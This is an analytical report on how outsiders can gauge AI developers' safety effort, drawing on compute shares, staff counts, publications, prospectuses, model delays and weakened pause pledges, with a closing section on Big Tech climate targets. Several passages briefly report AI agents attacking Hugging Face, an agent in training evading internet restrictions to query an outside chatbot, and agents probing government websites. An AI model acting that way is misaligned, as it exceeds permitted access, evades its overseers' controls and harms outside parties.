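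The form that Dean and Larsen propose also separates safety research from the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. In their invented example, research with little effect on capabilities takes 4% of all compute and the classifiers take another 4%. A company with those numbers could report a safety share of 4% or 8%, or 6% if it counted only the research and divided it by research compute. To avoid part of this problem in audits of a minimum safety share, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute, so auditors would not have to decide whether each project was really about safety.

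The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company has acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for measuring this, according to Business Today. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor figures such as this one.

METR's review of Anthropic was about the speed of AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the review had begun well before the plan for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. METR's access to internal data therefore does not confirm that Anthropic classified its July computing jobs correctly.

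## What do staff lists, publications and company accounts show?

Outsiders can gather some evidence even if a developer is unwilling to measure its own safety work. They can look up employees who describe their jobs online, read the research that companies publish and, now that several developers have sold shares to the public, study their accounts.

### Safety staff

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the big AI developers for figures on their safety staff. They declined, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. According to the column, which Mint republished, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI). It estimated that the four companies had more than 11,000 employees, which would make safety staff about 3.4% of the total.

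Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. Its broad definition covered aligning models with human values, keeping systems secure and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Many engineers at these companies have the vague title "member of technical staff", and Glass.ai included people with titles like this if they might work on safety. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people to report security flaws. Bug hunters are usually outsiders, so they probably raised the safety count of 373 but not the total of 11,000.

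The method also misses people. An engineer without a LinkedIn profile may not appear online at all, and security staff have good reasons to keep their profiles vague. If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the true share was about 6.8%. A share of one fifth would mean 2,200 safety staff, almost six times as many as Glass.ai found. An undercount that large seems unlikely, given how widely safety staff were defined.

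The choice of total affects the share here as much as it does for compute. The 11,000 employees presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who do neither safety work nor capability research. If half of the employees were researchers and engineers, the 373 would make up 6.8% of that half, compared with 3.4% of all employees. If Glass.ai had also missed half of the safety staff, the share would be nearly 14%. A critic who wants a low number and a company that wants a high one could therefore differ by a factor of four, both using plausible assumptions.

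Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 to Anthropic. Anthropic objected that it had built safety into all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI as their day job. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said the estimates were too low, but none of the three companies gave its own figure. xAI did not respond.

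Anthropic's objection is reasonable. An engineer who removes instructions for growing pathogens from a model's training data is doing safety work, but may well have a profile that mentions only data. People who do this work part of the time are hard to count. If ten engineers each spend a fifth of their time on safety, Glass.ai would probably count none of them, and a company that wanted to look good could count all ten. The fair figure is two full-time engineers, but only the company can work that out, by asking its managers how their teams spend their time. That is no harder than sorting a week of computing jobs by purpose, as Anthropic did in July.

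The column does not give a separate headcount for Anthropic. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed review of the share prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi. Dividing 119 by 5,300 gives 2.2%, but the 119 were counted in March and the company was growing quickly. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees in March, the share would have been about 4%.

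Anthropic's compute figure allows a rough check of Glass.ai's figure of 119 people. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models, so a team that uses 6% of research compute should make up more than 6% of the research staff. The 119 people would exceed that share if Anthropic had fewer than about 2,000 research staff. That is quite possible given the company's size in March, so the Glass.ai figure isn't obviously wrong.

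A headcount also doesn't measure what a team achieves. The columnist points out that a core team of about a dozen people, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. He or she uses this to argue that technology companies get a lot of publicity for good works that involve very few of their staff. But the example also shows that 0.3% of a company's employees can solve a famous problem. People who think safety research depends on a few good ideas will worry less about 3.4% than people who think it depends on thousands of hours of testing.

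A headcount also doesn't measure how much authority safety staff have. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in his farewell note of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". A staff list would show that he left, but not his complaint about how the company made decisions.

The columnist also suggests that safety may not be the priority the companies claim, because an outsider has to scrape the web to count the people who work on it. This is weaker evidence than the count itself, because AI developers keep most details of their work private, as the column acknowledges. They would probably be just as unwilling to say how many people work on training models.

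### Job advertisements

Glass.ai's count describes a single moment, but Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* archives job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI daily, so researchers can follow recruitment over time. They could check, for example, whether OpenAI advertised more safety jobs in the weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, or whether a developer that promised a larger safety team ever tried to hire one. Job postings also describe duties, which makes them easier to classify than job titles such as "member of technical staff".

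But job postings show the jobs a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has 1,000 employees, 40 of them in safety. It advertises 200 jobs, 16 of them in safety. Safety then accounts for 8% of its advertised jobs and 4% of its staff. If it fills every job, 56 of its 1,200 employees will work on safety, or 4.7%. Even a company that starts recruiting much more heavily for safety will take years to change the composition of its staff through hiring.

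One advertisement may lead to several hires or to none, and companies often leave an advertisement up because they are always looking for a certain kind of engineer. A count of postings also misses people who move between teams. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the people who had built its models would need to put more effort into checking that the models were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If he moved 200 engineers to safety work the next day, the archive would not show it.

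### Publications

A company's publications are easier to collect than information about what its employees do. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023.

Finke gave the title of each item to a Google language model, Gemini-Flash-3, and asked for the probabilities that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety research if the probability for safety was above 50%. Finke then fitted a curve made of straight segments for each company to estimate the probability that an item published at a given time was about safety.

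The share of Anthropic's output that was about safety fell over time, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data. OpenAI's share rose and DeepMind's rose slightly, although much of DeepMind's output was about applications and experimental capabilities. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that people judging only by recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally.

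The numbers are too small for a firm ranking of the companies. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post can change a year's share by about 17 percentage points. The 90% confidence intervals around the companies' curves overlap or nearly do.

Rounding adds to the uncertainty. If the language model gave each of ten titles a 45% chance of being about safety, Finke's method would count none of them, although those estimates imply four or five, and raising each chance to 55% would make it count all ten. Many publications are borderline like these, such as a report that presents a new model's abilities along with its safety test results, and a title rarely shows how much of the work is about safety.

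Some of the decline in Anthropic's safety share may have occurred because Finke did not count posts on the company's separate alignment blog. A reader commenting on the cross-posted version of Finke's article pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only there, and Finke agreed that a second version should include them. If Anthropic used that blog more in later years, its safety share on the main site would fall even if its researchers wrote just as much about safety as before.

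A more basic problem is that companies choose what to publish. Developers have good commercial reasons to hide methods that make their models more capable, since competitors could copy them, and much less reason to hide safety research. Another reader made this point and argued that nobody could answer Finke's question from public sources, because the companies publish little of the work that matters most. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that this rarely happens with research that improves the leading models.

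An invented example shows how much this can distort the share. A developer has 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety. It publishes 8 of the safety projects and 8 of the other 90, so half of its publications are about safety. The next year it launches several products and publishes 24 of the other 90, but still 8 of the safety projects. Safety falls to a quarter of its publications, even though its safety research hasn't changed. Finke offered a similar explanation for Anthropic, whose product teams, such as the one behind the programming tool Claude Code, may simply have become more vocal.

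DeepMind's figures have a different bias. The company does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models and that it can publish freely, so safety makes up a smaller share of its publications than it would at a company that worked only on chatbots. Safety researchers at DeepMind also told Finke that they had more trouble getting resources or permission to publish. If that's right, the index is missing some of their work.

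Finke counted every item equally, although one may take one person a week and another may take fifty people a year. Finke suggested using preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) and weighting them by the number of authors. This would bring the count closer to effort, but it would still leave out any work that a company does not publish. At best, publications show that a company does some safety research and what it is about, but they are a poor guide to how much of the company's effort goes into that research.

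### Why a company's accounts do not list safety

Company accounts should be the best outside source, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. Accounts also cover work that a company never publishes. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and describes itself on the cover as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty to balance these interests doesn't require the company to spend any particular amount on them.

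Reuters took its 2025 figures, $12.65 billion in operating expenses and $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, from a draft it saw in September. The public version is consistent with the figure for operating expenses. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for the year, which add up to $12.65 billion.

Anthropic's draft IPO filing included no figure for safety spending. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company called its safety efforts "resource-intensive", and said that their returns were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* adds that safety research competes with model development for computing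 power, money and skilled researchers.

Anthropic's accounts group costs by function, so they have no separate line for safety. Research into whether a model is lying and research into making it write better code both go under research and development. According to Tom's Hardware, that heading consists mostly of compute, which Anthropic manages as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". To report safety spending separately, its accountants would have to decide which computing jobs and which parts of people's salaries counted as safety.

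Companies probably record some safety costs outside research and development. The classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse run alongside the product, so their compute may count as a cost of serving customers. The pay of lawyers who write safety policies may count as general overheads. A complete total for safety would have to include part of almost every heading in the accounts.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Safety research took 6% of research compute in the one week of July that Anthropic measured. If it took the same share of the $5.93 billion, it used about $360 million of compute, or roughly 2% of Anthropic's total expenses of $16.98 billion (revenue of $16.29 billion plus an operating loss of $693 million). Salaries would raise that share. If Anthropic employed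 300 safety researchers at an average cost of $1 million a year, which is only a guess, they would have added $150 million over the half-year and brought the share to about 3%.

Any such share goes out of date quickly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. That implies expenses of $17.53 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined. Safety spending would have had to double from its average in those quarters to keep the same share.

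Chips seem to have been scarcer than money at Anthropic, despite its talk of limited funds. On 30 September the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover all its expenses at the third quarter's rate for nearly two years. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, but only $69.8 billion of this was due within twelve months. Anthropic said in the prospectus that its customers consistently wanted more compute than it had available.

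When chips are scarce, a company's accounts understate what safety research costs, because they leave out the revenue those chips could have earned by serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If it had used the $360 million of safety compute to serve customers at the same rate, it could have earned up to $2.4 billion more. The true figure is probably much lower, since additional customers may pay less than existing ones. Capability research forgoes revenue in the same way, so counting the lost revenue doesn't change safety's share of research.

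The wording of a prospectus is weaker evidence than its numbers. Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of Anthropic's draft, compared with about 38 of 277 pages at SpaceX, which owns xAI. A long list of warnings helps protect a company against lawsuits and takes little more than its lawyers' time to produce. Investors also have reasons to dislike a company that promises to give up revenue for safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, the prospectus may make Anthropic seem less committed than it is. A more suspicious reader could reasonably reply that Anthropic told its investors the truth and exaggerated to everyone else.

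Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its share offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. As a listed company, it will have to publish accounts regularly. If it keeps the same headings, an extra $500 million will raise the same line whether it is spent on safety research or on a larger model, and investors won't be able to tell which.

### Prospectuses compared

MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, disclosed more than Anthropic about how they use compute. Epoch AI used their listing documents to separate research compute from inference and from staff costs. The shares below are percentages of total expenses, including the cost of serving customers.

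| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $314 million | $312 million | $12.65 billion |
| Research compute | 45% | 59% | Not separate |
| Inference compute | 12% | 3% | Not separate |
| All compute | 57% | 62% | 58% |
| Staff | 15% | 23% | Not separate |
| Other | 27% | 15% | Not separate |

Although Anthropic is far larger, all three companies spent around 60% of their money on compute. None of the spending categories covers safety alone. Still, the Chinese documents show that a listed AI developer can publish its research compute, the total from which Anthropic calculated its 6%. If Anthropic published that total every quarter, outsiders could convert its percentages into dollars without relying on estimates.

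The breakdown also shows why work that depends mainly on people looks small when measured by spending. MiniMax's entire payroll was 15% of its expenses. If a tenth of its staff worked on safety and used very little compute, safety would account for only about 1.5% of its spending. The safety team's share of staff would be more than six times its share of spending.

Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate the company's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for compute. It warned that the estimate was somewhat speculative. The prospectus figures are 30% higher for total costs but only 8% higher for compute. About four-fifths of the error was in the remaining costs, which were $5.3 billion rather than the estimated $2.9 billion. One likely reason is that the reported loss excluded depreciation and some other costs. OpenAI has not published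 a prospectus, and outside estimates of its spending may have the same weakness. Safety salaries are among the non-compute costs, where such estimates are least accurate.

SpaceX's accounts are a poor comparison for Anthropic's. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* contrasts SpaceX's loss of $4.2 billion over 2024 and 2025 with Anthropic's loss of more than $50 billion. But about $34 billion of Anthropic's loss was an accounting charge in 2025, caused by a rise in the company's own value, and its operating losses over the two years were $11 billion. SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites, so its total loss shows little about what it spends on AI, let alone on making AI safe.

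Developers' contracts for future computing don't specify what the chips are for, so some of the money could go to safety research. Critics sometimes compare safety spending with the full value of these contracts, which makes safety spending look tiny. If safety research keeps the 3% to 4% of all compute that it seems to have now, it will account for $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes over the next twelve months. Anthropic hasn't promised to keep that share.

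### Money given away

AI developers and the charities connected with them have also promised large sums to people outside the companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion, including $1 billion for the first year. At that rate, the full amount would take 25 years to spend. The commitment covers health research as well as protection against the risks of AI, so only part of it is for safety. A fair test would count only the grants that the foundation has paid for safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, has a fund for outside safety researchers.

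Anthropic has made similar promises. In its prospectus it committed $200 million to working with governments on how AI changes the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This may be valuable, but economic research doesn't make a model less likely to cause harm. Kahawatungu, a Kenyan news outlet, reports in *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, the shares outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 5% of them would be worth about $55 billion, more than four times the company's total expenses in 2025.

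Gifts on this scale could pay for far more safety research than the companies do. But they don't show how a developer divides its own resources, because they usually come from outside its budget. If Larkfield's founders gave a foundation $1 billion in shares, the cost would fall on the founders. Larkfield would have the same chips and staff as before, and its safety researchers would still use $240 million of compute out of $10 billion in expenses. If Larkfield issued new shares for the foundation instead, each existing shareholder would own a slightly smaller part of the company, but its managers would still not have to take any chips away from products.

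The value of such a gift also depends on the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, 34% above the offer price. A holding worth $55 billion at the offer price would have been worth about $74 billion at the opening, without any further donation. A foundation that holds shares in an AI developer becomes richer when the developer's products sell well, which may make it less critical of the developer.

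Funding outside researchers can't fully replace work inside a company. Outside researchers can study a model after its release and publish awkward results that an employee might have to keep quiet. But they normally can't stop a training run, change how the company trains its next model or see the versions it never releases. A developer's total giving could look excellent because it funds a dozen university groups, even if it is closing its own safety team.

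Gifts of compute are an exception. If a developer lets outside researchers use its chips for free, its product teams can't use those chips, and the hours would appear in a compute ledger beside the developer's other jobs. An outsider could then count those hours toward the developer's safety share, as long as the developer had not already counted them as a donation.

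## What do delayed and withheld models show?

A developer that keeps a finished model off the market, or starts training one late, gives up sales, an opportunity cost that never appears in its accounts. Larkfield, the invented developer, spends $300 million a year on safety staff and compute. If it withholds a model that would have earned $50 million a week after the cost of serving customers, it gives up another $300 million in six weeks, but its reported safety share stays at 3%.

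The revenue a company gives up can be better evidence of its priorities than its budget. A fast-growing company can spend more on safety without taking anything from its products, or make its safety budget look larger by relabelling existing work. When it delays a model for safety reasons, it directly gives up revenue from its core product. But the delay is weak evidence if the model wasn't ready or few customers wanted it, because the company then lost little by waiting.

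### The delays of 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, its most capable at the time, in February 2026. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks and made them generally available. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed this delay first among nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. He thought it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Part of that lead would have disappeared anyway, since by October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

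OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company announced on 18 August that it had stopped, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) for several weeks. It released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

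In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause of all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had evaded internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By the end of November it had released another new model, GPT-6.2.

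Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, contains the longest list of measures. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. The Associated Press, carried by WPXI, reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Scripps News reported that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

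Much work continued in the meantime. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in his notes to the essay that smaller research projects were still running and would make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

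The OpenAI pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary sacrifice than they appear, because a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about safety. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because the company gave up a planned product after warnings from its own researchers. Anthropic's November delay would be stronger still if, as Amodei says, nothing forced it.

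### Moving staff and waiting 14 days

Anthropic also moved staff into safety work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already left other teams, mainly reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were following them. This second group is only about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but it is a large addition to the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found there in March, even if the true number of safety staff was twice that.

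A transfer is better evidence than a new hire because the capability team immediately loses someone. But some of the transferred staff will protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. The company is moving research into restricted computing clusters partly to keep competitors from stealing its methods, and it says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It would have good reason to do both even if it cared only about profit.

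The other new measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Researchers can still use it for safety, security and alignment once the company has cleared it for internal use. The rule matters because a developer can benefit from a model it withholds from customers by using it to build the next one. But Anthropic probably gives up little by waiting, because capability researchers can keep using the previous model and only go without the new model's improvements for two weeks.

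### What would a six-week delay cost?

Suppose that Anthropic's revenue is running at $90 billion a year when the delayed model would have come out. This is close to an analyst's forecast of $89.1 billion for December, which MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reports. Suppose also that the new model would raise revenue by 10% from its first day, that its release slips by exactly six weeks, and that no existing customers leave. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, as it did in the first half of 2026. The calculation is then:

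forgone profit = annual revenue × increase from the new model × (weeks lost ÷ 52) × share kept

= $90 billion × 0.10 × (6 ÷ 52) × 0.85 ≈ $0.9 billion

| Assumption changed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| None | $0.9 billion |
| The model raises revenue by 2% | $0.2 billion |
| The model raises revenue by 30% | $2.6 billion |
| Other research recovers three of the six weeks | $0.4 billion |
| Anthropic extends the delay to twelve weeks | $1.8 billion |
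| Rivals also take 5% of existing revenue for a year | $4.7 billion |
| 2% increase, three weeks lost | $0.1 billion |
| 30% increase, twelve weeks lost, and rivals take 5% for a year | $9.1 billion |

The highest estimate is about a hundred times the lowest. The first estimate, $0.9 billion, is about two and a half times the roughly $360 million of compute that Anthropic's safety research may have used in the first half of 2026. The lowest is a quarter of that amount.

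Even the lowest figure could be too high. Anthropic's customers already want more compute than it can supply, so a better model would bring in more money only if the company could charge more for the same chips or serve more customers with them. Anthropic could also rent out the computing time that pretraining would have used in November and December, or sell it to customers, although it will need chips for pretraining later. Because a model takes months to finish after pretraining starts, most of the lost revenue would fall in 2027, when many other things will also affect sales.

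OpenAI's revenue shows how hard such a cost would be to detect afterwards. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German report that relays the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, only slightly higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. OpenAI might have met the target if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn. But the newspaper attributed the shortfall to the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2, and customers might have responded no better to the withheld model.

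The delay is easier to measure in time than in money. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because, in his view, leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest US rival, and about 15% of a nine-month lead over a Chinese developer. These shares depend on Amodei's view of the race and assume that rivals don't slow down as well.

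### Weaker promises to pause

Developers were giving up promises to delay models even as they delayed them in practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, and it had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That same month, Anthropic first had Mythos and began to withhold it from the public.

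Other companies made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own as they approached red lines. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0. The index also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement, and recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It used evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the pauses later in the year.

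Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions". OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind set comparable conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the companies offered to pause first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Such a promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals agree, and the company can be fairly sure that at least one of them won't.

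The companies' defence is that stopping alone would achieve little and might make things worse. If the most careful developer stopped, the others would continue and a less careful one would take the lead. The developer that stopped would also have less revenue for safety research and less influence over the industry. Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can raise standards elsewhere only if it is at the frontier. In his first essay on pacing, published in September, he wrote that any slowdown had to fit within US companies' lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them (Qubit, *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket*, 2026).

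This is a serious argument against an indefinite pause by one company, but a much weaker one for dropping a promise of a short pause. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a leading developer can stop for a while without losing its position. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set an example from second place too. He also believes the US lead over China is larger than Amodei thinks, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would still oppose it, competition with China isn't his main objection.

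The 14-day wait gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic has chosen to wait. The two positions are consistent, since a legal wait would delay Anthropic's US rivals equally. But the voluntary wait is still much shorter than he considers desirable.

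Dropping the pledge also changed what outsiders can infer from a delay. Under a firm promise, they could have asked whether a model had crossed the line and whether Anthropic had stopped. Now Anthropic delays models at its own discretion. The November delay is some evidence that the company will wait when it has plenty of money and is among the leaders, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it were running out of cash and a rival had just released a better model.

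### Other reasons to delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45. This is weak evidence that the delay was good for business, because the rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, more than 200 times the first estimate of what the delay would cost, and other events could also have raised the price. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forces funds that track them to buy the shares, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The shares were also recovering from a 26.5% fall in their first four days, finanzen.at reported in *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026), and had already gained 11% on the previous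 trading day.

Investors had known about most of the delay since October, when Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month. A loss of $0.9 billion would also be less than 0.1% of the company's value, far too small to notice when the share price was moving by 10% or more in a day. The rise is therefore almost no evidence of whether the delay was a sacrifice.

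Anthropic's motive for the delay is unclear. In its prospectus, the company said the delay would help protect its model weights from theft. Five weeks later, Amodei gave alignment as a second reason. Better security makes the public safer, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. Anthropic may have been working on alignment all along and mentioned only security to investors, or it may have found a second use for a delay it had already planned.

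A reputation for caution has commercial value too. Amodei wrote in the essay that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices when candidates mentioned them. Easier recruitment or more trust from customers may therefore offset some of the cost of a delay. The delay also supports Amodei's case for legislation, because a company that has already slowed down a little can more easily ask Congress to slow everyone down.

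Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is the most detailed sceptical account. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that the products due to earn money this quarter arrived on schedule. The writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The article also contrasts Amodei's essay with a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Washington. The bill would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules, whereas the essay supports letting states go further.

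Anthropic's internal records could distinguish between most of these explanations. A dated training plan would show whether the model, the data and the chips were ready in November. If the new data centre was late, the company merely missed a deadline. A compute ledger would show whether the reserved chips went to safety research, paying customers or other capability research during the six weeks. It would also show whether anyone used a new model for capability work during its 14-day wait. The evaluators Anthropic is letting into the company could check both records without publishing its secrets.

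Written criteria for starting in January would help even more, if Anthropic set them before it knew the results. If the delay is about alignment, at least one criterion should concern how the model behaves, and the company should wait longer if the model fails that test, even when the weights are secure. If the delay is mainly about theft, pretraining should start as soon as the restricted clusters are ready. Outsiders could partly check for themselves what happens to the transferred staff. If most of the 100 are back on capability teams by the spring, the transfer was a short project to prepare for one training run, and Anthropic will have given up much less than it seemed to in November.

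## Are climate targets keeping pace with data-centre growth?

Outsiders can check climate promises more easily than safety promises, because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta publish their emissions every year. Their latest reports show that emissions rose 16% at Amazon, 18% at Google, 25% at Microsoft and 45% at Meta. All four link much of the rise to the data centres they are building for AI.

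### The targets

Each company has promised to bring its net emissions to zero or below, and has also set goals for clean electricity and for water.

| Company | Emissions | Electricity | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero across operations and value chain by 2030 (base year 2019) | Carbon-free supply in every hour and every region by 2030 | Replenish more than it consumes by 2030 |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030; by 2050, remove all it has ever emitted (base year 2020) | Match 100% of annual use with renewable energy (reached in fiscal 2025) | Replenish more than it withdraws by 2030 |
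| Amazon | Net zero across operations by 2040 (base year 2019) | Match 100% of annual use with renewable energy by 2025 (reached in 2023) | Data centres return more than they use by 2030 |
| Meta | Net zero across value chain in 2030, now under review (base year 2021 for interim limits) | Continue to match 100% of annual use with clean and renewable energy | "Water positive" in 2030 |

The value chain includes suppliers, so these targets cover chip manufacturing as well as the electricity that runs the chips. Carbon negative means removing more carbon than the company emits.

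Of the four, only Meta has put its main target in doubt. In a report published on 19 November 2026, it said it was "re-evaluating" its 2030 net-zero goal and its interim milestones, according to Scripps News' *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar*. It has not proposed a new date. In July it had left RE100, a group of companies that pledge to use only renewable electricity. The Straits Times' *Meta quits clean energy pledge amid gas-powered data centre push* reports that the Climate Group, the non-profit that runs RE100, said Meta could no longer meet the criteria because it had invested in new gas power. Meta replied that it still aimed to match its electricity use with 100% clean energy.

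Meta has reworded that aim slightly. In its *2025 Sustainability Report Executive Summary* (2025), the company promised to match 100% of "our electricity use"; it now promises to match 100% of "our annual electricity use". Meta was already matching by the year, so the added word clarifies the promise without weakening it. Annual matching lets surplus solar power at noon offset gas power used at midnight.

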